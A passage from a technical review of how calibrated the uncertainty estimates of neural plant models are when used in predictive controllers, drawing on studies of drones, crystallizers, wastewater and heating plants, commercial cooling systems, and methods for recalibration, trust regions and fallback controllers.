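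Training with randomly perturbed values of mass and thrust restored success to 65 and 68, but this repair could also do harm. A separate network estimated the wind from the vehicle's motion, using the same mass and thrust values as the predictor. When only the wind estimator received wrong values, the repaired version did better than the original, with 56 successes against 49. When both components received the same wrong values, as they would from a shared source, the original did better, with 67 against 56. Its wind estimate had compensated for the predictor's error, and the repair weakened this compensation. With the opposite error, the difference was too uncertain to show which version was better. The study has no error bars to recalibrate, but correcting one part of a controller in isolation carries the same risk.

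### Poor control on familiar inputs

The strongest evidence against distribution shift as a general explanation comes from a hardware experiment in which a drone tilts a beam to roll a ball to a target. *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* compares a physics model with two learned corrections to it. One correction is structured, with terms for the shape of the beam and for friction, and the other is a small neural network.

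| Model | Position error after 1 s on recorded data | Remaining error, constant target | Average error, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | baseline | 3.6 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Structured correction | 20% lower | 1.8 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Neural correction | 36% lower | 19.4 cm | 12.8 cm |

The neural model controlled the ball worst, even though it predicted the recorded motion best. It completed only 48 of 54 runs, while the other two models completed all of theirs. Most of the network's inputs in the loop stayed close to the training data, so distribution shift may not explain the poor control. The shares of points beyond the threshold, 15% and 18%, are averages over very different runs. Some runs with no such points still had large tracking errors, and across all 54 runs the error did not rise consistently with the share of such points.

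This counts against the idea that control fails mainly because the plant reaches states outside the training data. It doesn't rule out a milder shift, in which familiar states become more or less frequent. With constant targets, the distribution of ball positions differed from the training data almost three times as much as it did in the offline tests, and Mittal and Gupta's experiment shows that a change in frequencies alone can ruin coverage. Coverage in the ball experiment can't be determined without error bars.

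The researchers examined other explanations, including the optimiser's failure to converge. With the neural model, 75 of 156 sampled problems did not converge within 2,000 updates, compared with three for the structured model. Better solver settings reduced the error on a moving target in the runs that finished, but not the remaining error on a constant target.

Another possible cause is how the models respond to the input. The physics model and the structured model predicted that slightly raising the drone's commanded velocity and holding it there would move the ball in one direction within the half-second horizon. The neural model predicted almost no movement, and in the opposite direction. The true response was not measured, so it is uncertain which model was right. But the neural model resembles the quadrotor models with the wrong motor effects, in that it predicts accurately for the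 inputs in the records while its prediction of what happens when the input changes is doubtful. An MPC optimiser relies on predictions of how changing the input affects the plant. Neither coverage on recorded data nor distance to the nearest training point tests these predictions. Testing them requires records in which the input varies independently of the state, and such records also repaired most of the Koopman models.

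## Evidence from reactors, crystallizers and cooling plants

Controllers of chemical and energy plants can't rely on hundreds of trial runs to find a safe margin, so they depend more on error bars that are right from the start. Researchers have used error bars to control two real commercial cooling plants and a simulated crystallizer, wastewater plant and heating network.

### A crystallizer whose variability changed

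In a slug flow crystallizer, air bubbles divide a solution into short slugs that travel along a tube, and crystals grow in each slug as a surrounding liquid cools it. In *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models*, Johnson, de Vries and colleagues used MPC to produce many large crystals in a simulated crystallizer. Very large crystals cause problems downstream, so the controller also had to keep the 90th percentile of crystal diameter below a limit.

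The detailed simulation was too slow for an optimiser. It served as the plant, and the researchers trained three faster neural models on 50,000 samples from it. They varied the inputs at random to produce these samples, with no controller running. The models predict 50 seconds ahead:

- a plain network predicts only the next measurement,
- a Bayesian last layer adds a variance, and the interval extends two standard deviations either side of the mean,
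- conformalized quantile regression uses separate networks for the lower and upper ends of the interval, then shifts both ends by a fixed amount computed from held-out errors.

On test data from similar random runs, the last layer's intervals contained 96.0% of the outcomes, close to the 95.4% expected for a Gaussian. The quantile intervals contained 95.1%, against a target of 95%, so an engineer would have had no reason to prefer either method.

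The controller used a scenario tree with three branches, one each for the upper end, middle and lower end of the interval. With the plain network, it used only one branch. After 29 minutes of control, the researchers cut the share of crystals in the feed from 1% to 0.1%.

| Model in the controller | Steps above the limit | Average relative violation | Average cost per step (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
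| Plain network | 31% | 3.7% | −5.28 |
| Bayesian last layer | 32% | 2.4% | −4.88 |
| Quantile regression | 8% | 1.0% | −4.25 |

If the error bars had been right and the plant had always run exactly at the tightened limit, about 2.5% of steps would have exceeded the original limit. The quantile controller exceeded it three times as often, mainly just after the feed changed. With the Bayesian last layer, violations were about as frequent as with no error bars, but smaller.

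The formula for the last layer's variance explains why. It adds a constant noise variance to a state-dependent term for the uncertainty about the output weights. On the training data, the state-dependent term averages at most the noise variance times the number of output weights divided by the number of samples. With 31 weights and 50,000 samples, that is 0.06% of the noise variance, so the error bar was practically constant.

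The real noise depended on the number of crystals in each slug. With a tenth as many crystals, the 90th percentile of their diameters varies about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much from slug to slug. If the error bar matched the noise before the change, a margin of two standard deviations would have shrunk to 0.63 standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding the limit would have risen from 2.3% to 26%. This rough estimate is fairly close to the 32% in the simulation.

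The quantile networks did better because the width of their intervals can vary with the state. A deep ensemble whose members each predict a variance could in principle do the same. The extra caution made the quantile controller's objective about 20% worse than the plain network's.

The disturbance in this test came from the feed, not from the controller. Johnson and colleagues measured coverage on test data and violations in the loop, but did not report coverage in the loop, so the results don't show how much of the quantile controller's 8% came from the optimiser's choices. The table also covers only one run per controller.

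In a second study, they trained the models on smaller datasets, ten at each of 24 sizes, and ran all 720 models in the controller. More data made the plain network's performance more consistent but did not reduce its violations, because a more accurate mean prediction still leaves no margin from the limit. With large datasets, the quantile controller consistently satisfied the limit. The Bayesian last layer did better than the plain network and slightly worse than the quantile networks.

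The researchers still recommend the last layer when data are scarce, because its weight uncertainty grows with extrapolation while the conformal correction stays fixed. This advice is based more on how the two methods work than on the violation counts.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Digital Twins*, developed the quantile approach further for additive manufacturing. Their network predicts the quantiles for the whole horizon in one pass, so the controller does not have to propagate uncertainty from step to step. They consider ensembles and Bayesian neural networks too slow for many engineering uses of MPC because both need repeated passes. However, the predicted quantiles represent the variability in the training data, and nothing makes the interval between them widen where there are no data.

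### A wastewater plant and error bars that shrink outside the data

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control Utilizing Bayesian Neural Networks* (Pohlodek, Alsmeier and colleagues, 2023) compares a BNN with a Gaussian process on a simulated wastewater plant. Bacteria in the plant consume a dissolved substrate, and the controller sets the flow rate. The controller's physical model contained the wrong law for bacterial growth, and the learned model predicted the resulting error. The researchers tested both learned models on held-out data. Lower is better in every row.

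| | Gaussian process, biomass | BNN, biomass | Gaussian process, substrate | BNN, substrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.205 | 0.264 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −0.277 | 0.478 | 0.148 | 0.043 |
| Miscalibration area | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.135 | 0.101 |

For the biomass, the BNN had a better miscalibration area than the Gaussian process but a much worse negative log-likelihood, another case in which two calibration measures rank the same models differently. The researchers trained the BNN on all the training data but the Gaussian process on only 92 selected points, to limit its computing time.

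A map of the biomass model's uncertainty showed a difference between the Gaussian process and the BNN that did not appear in the test scores. The Gaussian process's uncertainty was very high wherever there were no data. The BNN's uncertainty was higher where data were sparse than where they were dense, but it fell again where there were none. A controller using the BNN would therefore have reduced its margin as it moved the plant beyond the data, where a larger margin was necessary.

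This did no visible harm in the closed-loop simulation. The controller had to keep the biomass, with 99% probability, in a band that narrowed to roughly 20 mg/L either side of the 1,046 mg/L target. When the feed varied, the biomass fell below the band if the controller used the learned model without error bars, but stayed inside with error bars from either the BNN or the Gaussian process.

Two features of the set-up made this easier. The training data came from an earlier MPC controller on the same plant, with targets within 10% of the later controller's, so the plant stayed in conditions like those in the training data. The learned correction also depended only on the biomass and the substrate. The balance equations supplied the effect of the flow rate, so feedback in the records could not obscure it as it did in the quadrotor models.

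A run in which the plant never exceeds its limit does not prove that the error bars are calibrated. A 30-day run has 240 control steps. At an allowed risk of 1% per step, a plant that always ran at the tightened limit should exceed the real limit two or three times. If it never does, the error bars may be too wide, or the plant may rarely have come close to the tightened limit.

*Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* reports a similar success in batch processes. With a 95% chance constraint, the first batch broke no limits in any of 20 simulations. This clearly improves on limiting only the mean prediction, but is weak evidence about calibration. If 14% of such batches broke a limit, 20 simulations would still show no violations about 5% of the time.

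### Updating the network while the plant runs

A fixed model can't correct an error bar that is wrong for the plant's current conditions. Bao and Mohammadpour Velni (2024), in *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Scenario-based Control Using Meta-learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore used two networks. The first is a Bayesian neural network (BNN) that models the system in general. The second takes the states and inputs of the last five steps and computes a correction to the BNN's weight distributions, which adapts the model to current conditions. They trained both networks together so that the corrected model predicts the next few steps well.

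The method was tested on an invented system with two states and two inputs. At each step, the controller drew 50 networks from the Bayesian neural network (BNN) and planned for three scenarios: the mean prediction, and three standard deviations above and below it. With the adapted BNN, the controller brought the system to its target within the limits, and the scenarios enclosed the real trajectory with high probability. With the global BNN, the first state never settled at zero.

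Bao and Mohammadpour Velni attribute this failure to inaccurate uncertainty estimates. The global BNN's intervals on the test data were much wider than the adapted BNN's, so it was not simply overconfident. Its mean prediction was also much less accurate. Because the two models differed in both mean and intervals, either could have caused the failure. Running the controller with the adapted BNN's mean and the global BNN's intervals would have separated the two effects.

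The training data also left out many inputs that the controller could use. The method assumes data from the whole permitted range of states and inputs. The controller could apply any input between −1 and 1, but the random training inputs stayed between −0.5 and 0.5. With two inputs, the data covered a quarter of the permitted combinations.

The target makes this gap important. When both states are close to zero, the first one follows approximately

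dx₁/dt = 10x₁ + 0.5u₂

A deviation therefore grows quickly, and the strongest permitted input can stop it only while it is smaller than 0.05. Inputs no larger than those in the training data can stop it only while it is below 0.025, so a modest error in the predicted effect of a strong input could determine whether the controller succeeds.

A newer approach updates a Bayesian last layer with every informative measurement. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, simulated a district heating network in which one station supplies hot water to five users. The controller chooses the supply temperature to minimise production costs and must keep the temperature at the most distant user within limits. The plant model is a recurrent network that carries information from step to step in six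 hidden states, and only its output layer is uncertain.

For this method, Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the true output stays within β standard deviations of the mean prediction at every step. Most neural controllers rely on this strong condition without proof. The factor β comes from a formula, so it doesn't need tuning on test data.

The proof assumes that the real plant has exactly the hidden dynamics of the trained network, with only the output weights unknown, and that the engineer knows how wrong the first guess of those weights could be. These assumptions rule out errors in the network's features, such as those in the earlier tanh example, where the features hid the approach to a limit. In a real heating network, the hidden layers would contain errors too, and the bound would not cover them.

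The controller also collects informative data. At each step it compares the costs of two plans: a cautious one, which respects the limits for every output within the error bars, and an optimistic one, which assumes the most favourable output. If the costs differ by more than a threshold, the controller steers the plant toward uncertain states that are still safe under the cautious limits. Otherwise it focuses on reducing costs. In the simulation, it started with output weights at 30% of their true values, saved about as much as a controller with a perfect model, and stayed within the limits.

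### Ten networks in two live cooling plants

Engineers at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested a neural ensemble on real equipment at two sites (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). One was a university campus, where a chiller plant cooled several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

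The controller's networks take 50 sensor values and 12 proposed settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. They predict the average energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings will reach. Because the networks predict these values directly instead of simulating the plant step by step, the controller is not MPC in the strict sense. Every five minutes, it evaluates up to 100,000 combinations of settings and applies one. Like an MPC optimiser, it searches a learned model for good actions, so it can choose settings that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

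The ensemble's ten networks minimise squared error and have no variance output, so the spread of their predictions is the only error bar. The controller uses the spread σ in three ways:

- It rejects any combination for which a predicted reading plus σ exceeds its limit.
- In 95% of its decisions, it picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus σ, which favours actions that the networks agree on.
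- In the other 5%, it subtracts σ and chooses at random, with a preference for low values. This favours promising but uncertain actions, which then provide new training data.

Suppose the water temperature must stay below 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average. The controller accepts the settings if the spread is 0.3 °F and rejects them if it is 0.5 °F. If the spread were a calibrated Gaussian standard deviation, this one-σ margin would allow up to a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. The margin is better understood as an adjustable penalty on unfamiliar actions than as a probability.

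The system never relied on the ensemble alone for safety. The plant returned to its usual rule-based controller if no combination passed these checks or if a reading violated a limit by more than the tolerated amount, and the operators could switch the learned controller off at any time.

Each trial lasted three months, with the learned and rule-based controllers running on alternate days. Adjusted for outdoor temperature and cooling load, energy use under the learned controller was about 9% lower at one site and 13% lower at the other. The learned controller kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rule-based one.

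Luo and colleagues report no comparison between the ensemble's spread and its errors. They also could not test the system with individual components removed, because weather and load varied so much that each comparison would have taken too long. The energy savings are therefore evidence for the whole system, including its rules and fallback, but not for the ensemble's calibration.

Their most informative finding about the predictions was that early models often used only the sensor readings and not the settings. The rule-based controller had chosen many of the same settings throughout the records, so a model could predict those records well without learning what the settings did. This is a full-scale example of the problem in the quadrotor study, where weak excitation led to badly wrong estimates of the motor effects.

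An ensemble gives little protection against this fault. If all ten networks ignore a setting, neither their predictions nor the spread changes with it. The penalty is then the same for every value of that setting, so it cannot steer the controller away from a bad one.

The engineers therefore tested the predicted effects. They took a recorded situation, changed only one setting, and compared the predicted change with the one they expected from historical data and expert knowledge. For example, they raised or lowered the chillers' temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked the predicted change in energy use. They combined a few dozen such comparisons into one score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

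The score improved when the engineers cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and used separate networks for different groups of predictions. They accepted that this sometimes raised the ordinary prediction error. The networks still did not capture some effects, such as how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use. To capture these, the engineers trained only on data from the learned controller, which had varied the settings more, and discarded the rule-based controller's data, although there was about ten times as much of it.

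The plants also changed during operation. Chillers lose efficiency as deposits build up and regain it after cleaning, and a sensor's readings can jump after recalibration. The engineers retrained the networks every day with the latest data. Even a perfect calibration test at the start of a trial would not have stayed valid for all three months.

### What process-control studies report

Much recent work on uncertainty in plant models measures calibration but does not report it for a running controller. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) builds physical balances into a Bayesian neural network (BNN). The constrained network's intervals had a coverage of 0.99 on test data, the same as an ordinary BNN's, but its uncertainty was smaller. *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* reports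 better calibration than competing methods on small datasets from two batch reactors. *Reusable Surrogate Models for Distillation Columns* (2025) adds conformal intervals to a neural model that replaces slow column simulations.

Forecasting studies address a different problem. In *Explainable Uncertainty Quantification for Wastewater Treatment Energy Prediction*, Khaled, Mallak and colleagues (2026) predict energy use from Melbourne treatment plant data and can trace the prediction intervals to individual input variables. These intervals could warn an operator that a forecast is unreliable.

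In building control, some methods use uncertainty to decide which data to collect. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) describes one that applies the input with the largest Monte Carlo dropout variance, because the model has most to learn there. It warns that this variance may be too small far from the training data. The method would then avoid some of the most informative experiments, leaving the gap in the data.

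It is hard to establish how often researchers check calibration in the loop. For a 2025 review, Karacelik searched a large database and found 172 publications on Bayesian methods and MPC, of which 22 were articles or conference papers that also involved neural networks, but did not count how many measured closed-loop calibration. The applications listed in the review date from 1997 to 2022, so they don't show current practice either.

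Most of the results in the review are measures of control performance: overshoot, settling time, tracking error, electrical distortion, time within a safe range of blood glucose, and video quality. Its summaries give no coverage figures for prediction intervals in operation. Some of the studies did not run a predictive controller. For example, two on industrial boilers only developed a neural model for MPC. Most of the studies did not test their models far outside the training region, so Karacelik considers the reliability of Bayesian methods in MPC uncertain.

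Reporting coverage in the loop would take little extra work. An MPC controller with error bars already computes an interval for the next measurement, which arrives one step later. A program only has to record whether the measurement fell inside the interval and whether the plant was close to a limit at the time. The district heating simulation ran for one day with a measurement every five minutes, which gives 288 checks. If the checks were independent and the true coverage were 95%, the standard error of the estimated coverage would be 1.3 percentage points, small enough to detect the large losses of coverage that the quadrotor study found.

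## Methods for restoring calibration in the loop

A log of which measurements fell inside their predicted intervals can also be used to correct those intervals. The simplest method adjusts the network's stated probabilities without changing the network. The other methods retrain the network, restrict the controller's plans, or switch to a simpler controller when conditions become unfamiliar.

### Recalibration after each round of operation

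*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds recalibration to the usual cycle of running a controller and retraining its model:

1. Run the controller and add the new transitions to all earlier data.
2. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the model on the training set.
4. For each transition in the calibration set, compute F(x⁺), the probability that the model gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred.
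5. Fit an increasing function R that maps each probability p to the fraction of these values that are at most p.
6. Replace the model's cumulative distribution F with R(F) and plan with it in the next round.

If the model's standard deviation is half the true one and the errors are Gaussian, only 80% of outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantile, so R(0.95) = 0.80. R reaches 0.95 at the stated 99.95% quantile, which becomes the new 95% quantile. The constraint margin therefore doubles from 1.645 to 3.29 stated standard deviations, which compensates for the understated standard deviation.

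The method works with any probabilistic model and needs little computation. It corrects the predicted distribution of each state variable separately, because correcting the joint distribution is intractable without approximations. According to *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the corrected intervals can be too wide if the predictions come from different families of distributions.

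In the 2019 results, recalibration raised the reward in the supermarket test from −20,506 to −16,793, an 18% improvement (the paper's text gives 14%). The gain came entirely from unmet demand, which fell from 17,358 units to 9,327, while spoilage rose from 3,148 units to 7,466. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, recalibrating an ensemble after every trial brought the controller close to the best known reward after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.

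These are gains in reward, and the curves for the simulated robots plot the best reward reached so far, so they don't show any later failures. On a simpler balancing task, the corrected error bars were narrower than the originals in early trials, which fits the finding that ensembles' error bars are often too wide on familiar data.

### The distribution that the theorem requires

The same paper proves that a calibrated model gives the correct value of a policy. This value is the expected sum of future rewards, with each step discounted by a factor γ, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The proof defines calibration under the product

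T(s′|s, a) · π(a|s) · σ_π(s)

where T is the true dynamics, π the policy and σ_π its long-run distribution of states. The model therefore has to be calibrated on the data that the evaluated policy would itself produce.

Under that distribution the result follows almost directly. The next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so the average value V satisfies V = r̄ + γV, where r̄ is the average reward, which gives V = r̄/(1 − γ). Calibration ensures that the model satisfies the same equation. But an engineer who had run the policy long enough to check the model's calibration could have averaged the rewards instead. An MPC optimiser has to compare plans it has not carried out, and the theorem would require the model to be calibrated for each of them.

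The algorithm does not provide this calibration. It pools the data from all rounds, so after ten equal rounds only a tenth of the calibration set comes from the latest controller, and none comes from the next one, which will plan with the new R. Using only recent data reduces this lag between the data and the controller but leaves fewer points. If the controller settles, successive rounds become alike and the lag stops mattering. If each correction changes where the plant runs, the rounds may converge or oscillate, as in the earlier reactor margin example.

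### Why one correction cannot fit every region

A correction fitted to the right distribution can still be wrong almost everywhere. In the earlier reactor example, the intervals were reliable in the ordinary region A but not in region B, just below the limit. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and recalibration multiplies every error bar by the same factor, chosen to give 95% coverage overall.

| Data used for recalibration | Factor | Coverage in A | Coverage in B |
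|---|---|---|---|
| Old records, 5% in B | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Closed loop, 60% in B | 2.2 | above 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Closed loop, 20% in B | 1.5 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| A and B separately | 0.90 in A, 2.48 in B | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Recalibrating on the old records changes nothing, because their average coverage is already right. Recalibrating on data from operation makes the intervals in A 2.4 times wider than necessary, while those in B still miss too often. If the wider intervals then cut the controller's time in B to 20%, the next recalibration would lower the widening factor to 1.5, and coverage in B would fall to 0.76. The factor depends on how much time the controller spends in each region, even though the model's errors within each region stay the same.

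*ConformaDecompose* (2026) describes the same problem in conformal regression, where a single threshold mixes errors from different regions and may be dominated by points irrelevant to the current prediction. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) tested the problem on simulated classification data by distorting correct probabilities differently in each region. Corrections with one global mapping did poorly. A mapping whose strength varied by location did better but could not remove every kind of local error. The paper's own method uses evidence from neighbouring points.

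Recent local methods differ in how they define a neighbourhood. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) is the closest to process data. Its models compress the inputs into a few latent variables, and the method divides the range of these variables into intervals and computes the error quantiles in each. This takes much less computing than refitting the model on many resampled datasets, but the result depends on the number of intervals and latent variables. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) instead learns a smooth map of where a model is overconfident or underconfident, then adjusts each confidence value accordingly. It corrects probabilities, such as a language model's confidence in its answers, so a plant model would need a version for quantiles.

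All these methods still need enough data from region B, and a correction for B as a whole cannot account for differences within it. If the error grows steeply between 476 and 480 K, a single factor for the region will be too large at the lower temperatures and too small at the higher ones.

Online methods keep adjusting as the plant changes. The rule that raised or lowered the running robots' margin after every step could be applied separately in each region. *ARCADE* (2025) updates a Bayesian dynamics model during operation and allows for abrupt changes in the dynamics. Its MPC controller uses this model and accounts for predictive uncertainty. The method changes the model as well as the error bars, as does adapting the Bayesian network to recent measurements, which Bao and Mohammadpour Velni did.

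### Retraining and deliberate excitation

Retraining can correct a wrong prediction, as it did for the hovering quadrotor, whereas recalibration can only widen the intervals around it. After retraining, the correction R no longer applies because it describes the old network's errors, so the engineer has to refit it on data that the new network has not seen.

Data from the deployed policy reveal little about inputs that this policy never applies, so retraining usually needs excitation as well.

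In the earlier one-state plant with the controller u = −x + e, raising the standard deviation of the excitation e from 0.02 to 0.1 cuts the uncertainty about the input's effect to a fifth. But it increases the standard deviation of the state from 0.108 to 0.120 and that of the input by about 40%. If x is a temperature in tens of kelvin, the controller has to run 0.2 K colder to keep the same 5% chance of exceeding a limit. A reactor that earns more at higher temperatures therefore earns less while the excitation lasts, and its cooling valve wears faster.

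The records contain no examples of weaker cooling near 480 K. Testing it there would be most useful but also riskiest, because it could start a runaway. Engineers can begin the tests at a lower temperature and move up in small steps, or only increase the cooling from its normal level. Tests with extra cooling show the effect of weaker cooling only if the response is nearly linear, which is doubtful close to a runaway.

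Some controllers retrain continuously. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* keeps the old stabilising controller active and changes the network's weights θ slowly with the update

θ ← θ − Γ∇L(θ)

where L is the loss and Γ the step size. For a single weight and a loss with curvature c, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − Γc, so the error shrinks only if Γ is below 2/c. The curvature of a real network's loss is too hard to compute during operation, so the simulation simply capped the size of the gradient. Bounded updates of this kind kept the oscillator from diverging, whereas the frozen network often failed. Without the cap, the network overreacted to brief fluctuations.

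When a network learns from one sample at a time, it also loses accuracy in conditions where the plant is not currently operating. After weeks of updates at 475 K, for example, a reactor model could become less accurate for start-up. Mixing stored data into the updates reduces this loss.

### Keeping plans where the model seems reliable

The controller can also avoid conditions in which its error bars are doubtful. An uncertainty penalty adds λσ to the objective the controller minimizes, where σ is the predicted uncertainty along the plan and λ is a weight the engineer chooses. A trust region forbids any plan in which σ exceeds a threshold κ. When a policy learns inside the model, the software can instead end each simulated run once σ exceeds κ.

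If engineers tune λ or κ by trial and error, an error in the overall scale of σ does little harm, but a threshold stated in kelvin requires σ to be correctly scaled.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) puts such a penalty into an MPC controller that improves its plans with gradients. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which tested a simulated four-legged robot, a heavier penalty narrowed the gap between the model's predicted reward and the reward in the simulator, but it also lowered the predicted reward. The paper also adapted the length of the simulated runs while training the model. This model's forecasts stayed coherent for 160 steps, whereas those of a model trained with a fixed length collapsed after 32. Policies trained with the two models did not clearly differ in performance.

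*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) tested the idea on a simulated vehicle. The researchers left a circle with a one-metre radius out of the training data and changed the dynamics inside it. The controller was allowed to cross the circle, but a penalty on uncertainty made it take a longer path around the circle and reduced its prediction errors. This worked because the uncertainty estimate was large inside the circle.

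Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, give a theoretical reason for cutting simulated runs short. They prove that a policy's true return is at least its predicted return minus

2r_max · Σ_t γᵗ · (t + 1) · Δ

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step, the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of the simulated run, and Δ is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions inside the trusted set. For ten steps without discounting, the sum of (t + 1) is 55. With Δ = 0.01, the policy can fall short by at most 1.1 r_max out of a possible 10 r_max.

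Computing Δ requires knowing the true dynamics, so Frauenknecht and colleagues instead use the disagreement between ensemble members and stop each simulated run where the disagreement exceeds the threshold κ. This assumes that the networks can represent the true dynamics and that their predictions are accurate when they agree. The reasoning is circular because the method uses the ensemble's own confidence to determine where the ensemble can be trusted.

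In the earlier reactor example, the ensemble's spread grew by only 0.022 K for each kelvin beyond the data. If each extra kelvin earned one unit of profit, the optimiser would keep heating unless the penalty weight on spread, λ, was above 45. At that weight, a genuine disagreement of 0.5 K at a safe, familiar state would incur a penalty of 23 units. With a spread threshold of κ = 0.3 K instead, the optimiser could still choose the state 10 K beyond the data, where the spread is 0.22 K but the error is 5.9 K.

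The method still outperformed earlier ones on standard simulated robots. One likely reason is that those robots keep collecting data under their current policy. When the ensemble is overconfident about some states, the policy leads the robot to them, and the resulting data correct the model. A plant with a frozen model does not get this correction, and a single visit to a misjudged state may exceed a limit.

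### Measuring distance from the data instead

Measures of distance or density can avoid the circularity of relying on the network's own uncertainty estimate because they compare a planned state and input directly with the records. They have to consider the state and input together. For example, under the feedback controller u = −x + e with weak excitation e, both x and u have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The values x = 0.1 and u = 0.1 are each ordinary, but together they require e = 0.2, which is ten times the standard deviation of the excitation. The Mahalanobis distance for this pair is also about 10, so it would flag an input whose effect the old records leave uncertain.

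| Measure | Based on | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Predictions of the trained networks | The members share an error |
| Affine cost of Fiedler and Lucia | Training points in the last hidden layer's features | The features merge different states |
| Gaussian process variance | Distance from the data, as set by a kernel | The kernel assumes too smooth a plant |
| Distance in states and inputs | The records and a scale for each variable | The model is wrong at familiar points or right at distant ones |

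The affine cost only partly avoids the problem, because the features still come from the network and can hide the approach to a limit, as in the tanh example.

Independence from the network has a drawback, which the oil-spill study illustrates. The Gaussian process's variance depended mainly on where the vessels had measured and only weakly on what they had found. Fleets guided by it spread over open water and took 24–52% of their measurements on the spill, compared with 55–83% for fleets guided by the best deep model. Casado-Pérez and colleagues then gave both sets of measurements to that deep model. For planners that used the Gaussian process's uncertainty, its fleets' data led to errors 11–25% higher. A plant controller would err in the opposite direction, avoiding states far from its data even where the model predicts them well.

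A distance limit also does not prevent errors within the range of the data. The neural model controlled the drone's ball poorly even though its inputs mostly stayed familiar. A distance limit therefore works best as an outer boundary, with separate tests of the input's effect inside it. Changing only the planner may help little if the model is poor. Among the three deep models in the oil-spill missions, the choice of model explained 80% of the variation in the final error, and the choice of planner explained 1%.

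### Detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching controllers

A controller that can't avoid unfamiliar conditions needs a safe fallback for them. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, a controller for a simulated car that has to pass a pedestrian. An ensemble of ten small networks predicts where the pedestrian will go. At each planning step, the controller computes ρ, the largest variance of the ten predictions in any direction. If ρ is at most a threshold C, the car plans around the mean prediction. If ρ is larger, the car ignores the networks and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at a known maximum speed.

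The researchers set the threshold C by conformal prediction, computing ρ for N held-out points and taking the K-th smallest value. For a new point from familiar conditions, ρ then exceeds C with a probability of at most 1 − K/(N + 1), which is 4.0% for N = 100 and K = 97. This probability is averaged over possible calibration sets, and the true rate varies between sets of 100 points with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Successive points on a pedestrian's path are correlated, so the calibration set contains only one random point from each path.

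Each controller ran in 20 simulations. In ordinary crossings, SODA-MPC got past the pedestrian 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the same controller without the switch. In the other test, the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car. SODA-MPC avoided every collision, but the controller without the switch and one with conformal margins calibrated on normal behaviour did not. A controller that always assumed the worst was also safe, but it never got past the pedestrian.

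The detector recognised 91.3% of unfamiliar points and raised false alarms on 4.4% of ordinary ones. With a large traffic-prediction network, the researchers flagged a whole path if any point on it exceeded the threshold. This detected 91.7% of unusual paths but also flagged 13.9% of ordinary ones. False alarms also accumulate when a plant is checked repeatedly. With one check every five minutes, a 4% false-alarm rate means 11 or 12 false alarms a day.

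The guarantee covers only false alarms, not the detection rate, which depends on the ensemble disagreeing when conditions are unfamiliar. Contreras and colleagues measured a detection rate of 91.3% for one kind of unusual behaviour, but another kind might cause less disagreement. If all the members make the same mistake, as in the reactor example, the alarm is not triggered. A distance measure could replace ρ in the same procedure, since the conformal step accepts any score.

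The unfamiliar conditions in this test also came from the pedestrian, not from the car's controller. In a plant, the learned controller may itself move the process to unfamiliar states. The fallback then brings the process back and the alarm stops, so the learned controller takes over and moves the process toward the same states again. To prevent this cycle, engineers can keep the fallback active until someone has examined the cause, but the plant loses production in the meantime.

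The fallback needs its own safety argument. The car's argument depends on the pedestrian's maximum speed, and the reactor's would depend on a bound on the heat of reaction and on enough cooling to remove it. The threshold has to trigger the alarm before the reaction releases heat faster than full cooling can remove it, because after that the fallback can no longer hold the temperature.

### Calibrating only what the decision needs

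Some errors in a forecast have no effect on the controller's choice, and correcting them uses up data. Preciado therefore calibrates the predicted value of the selected plan instead of the whole forecast. Suppose that the value of a plan a is

U(a, p) = c(a) + r(a) · p

where p is the forecast of an uncertain quantity, c(a) is the part of the value that does not depend on it, and r(a) is the change in value per unit of p. If the forecast is V and the outcome is Y, the controller misjudges its chosen plan a\* by r(a\*)(Y − V). Decision calibration requires this error to average zero:

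E[r(a\*)(Y − V)] = 0

An unbiased forecast can fail the test. Let V be the forecast temperature of a reactor's feed. During start-up, each extra kelvin saves one unit of heating cost, so r = 1. Near the temperature limit, each extra kelvin requires one more unit of cooling, so r = −1. If the forecast is 1 K too low during start-up and 1 K too high near the limit, equally often, its average error is zero, but the controller underestimates the value of its plan by one unit every time.

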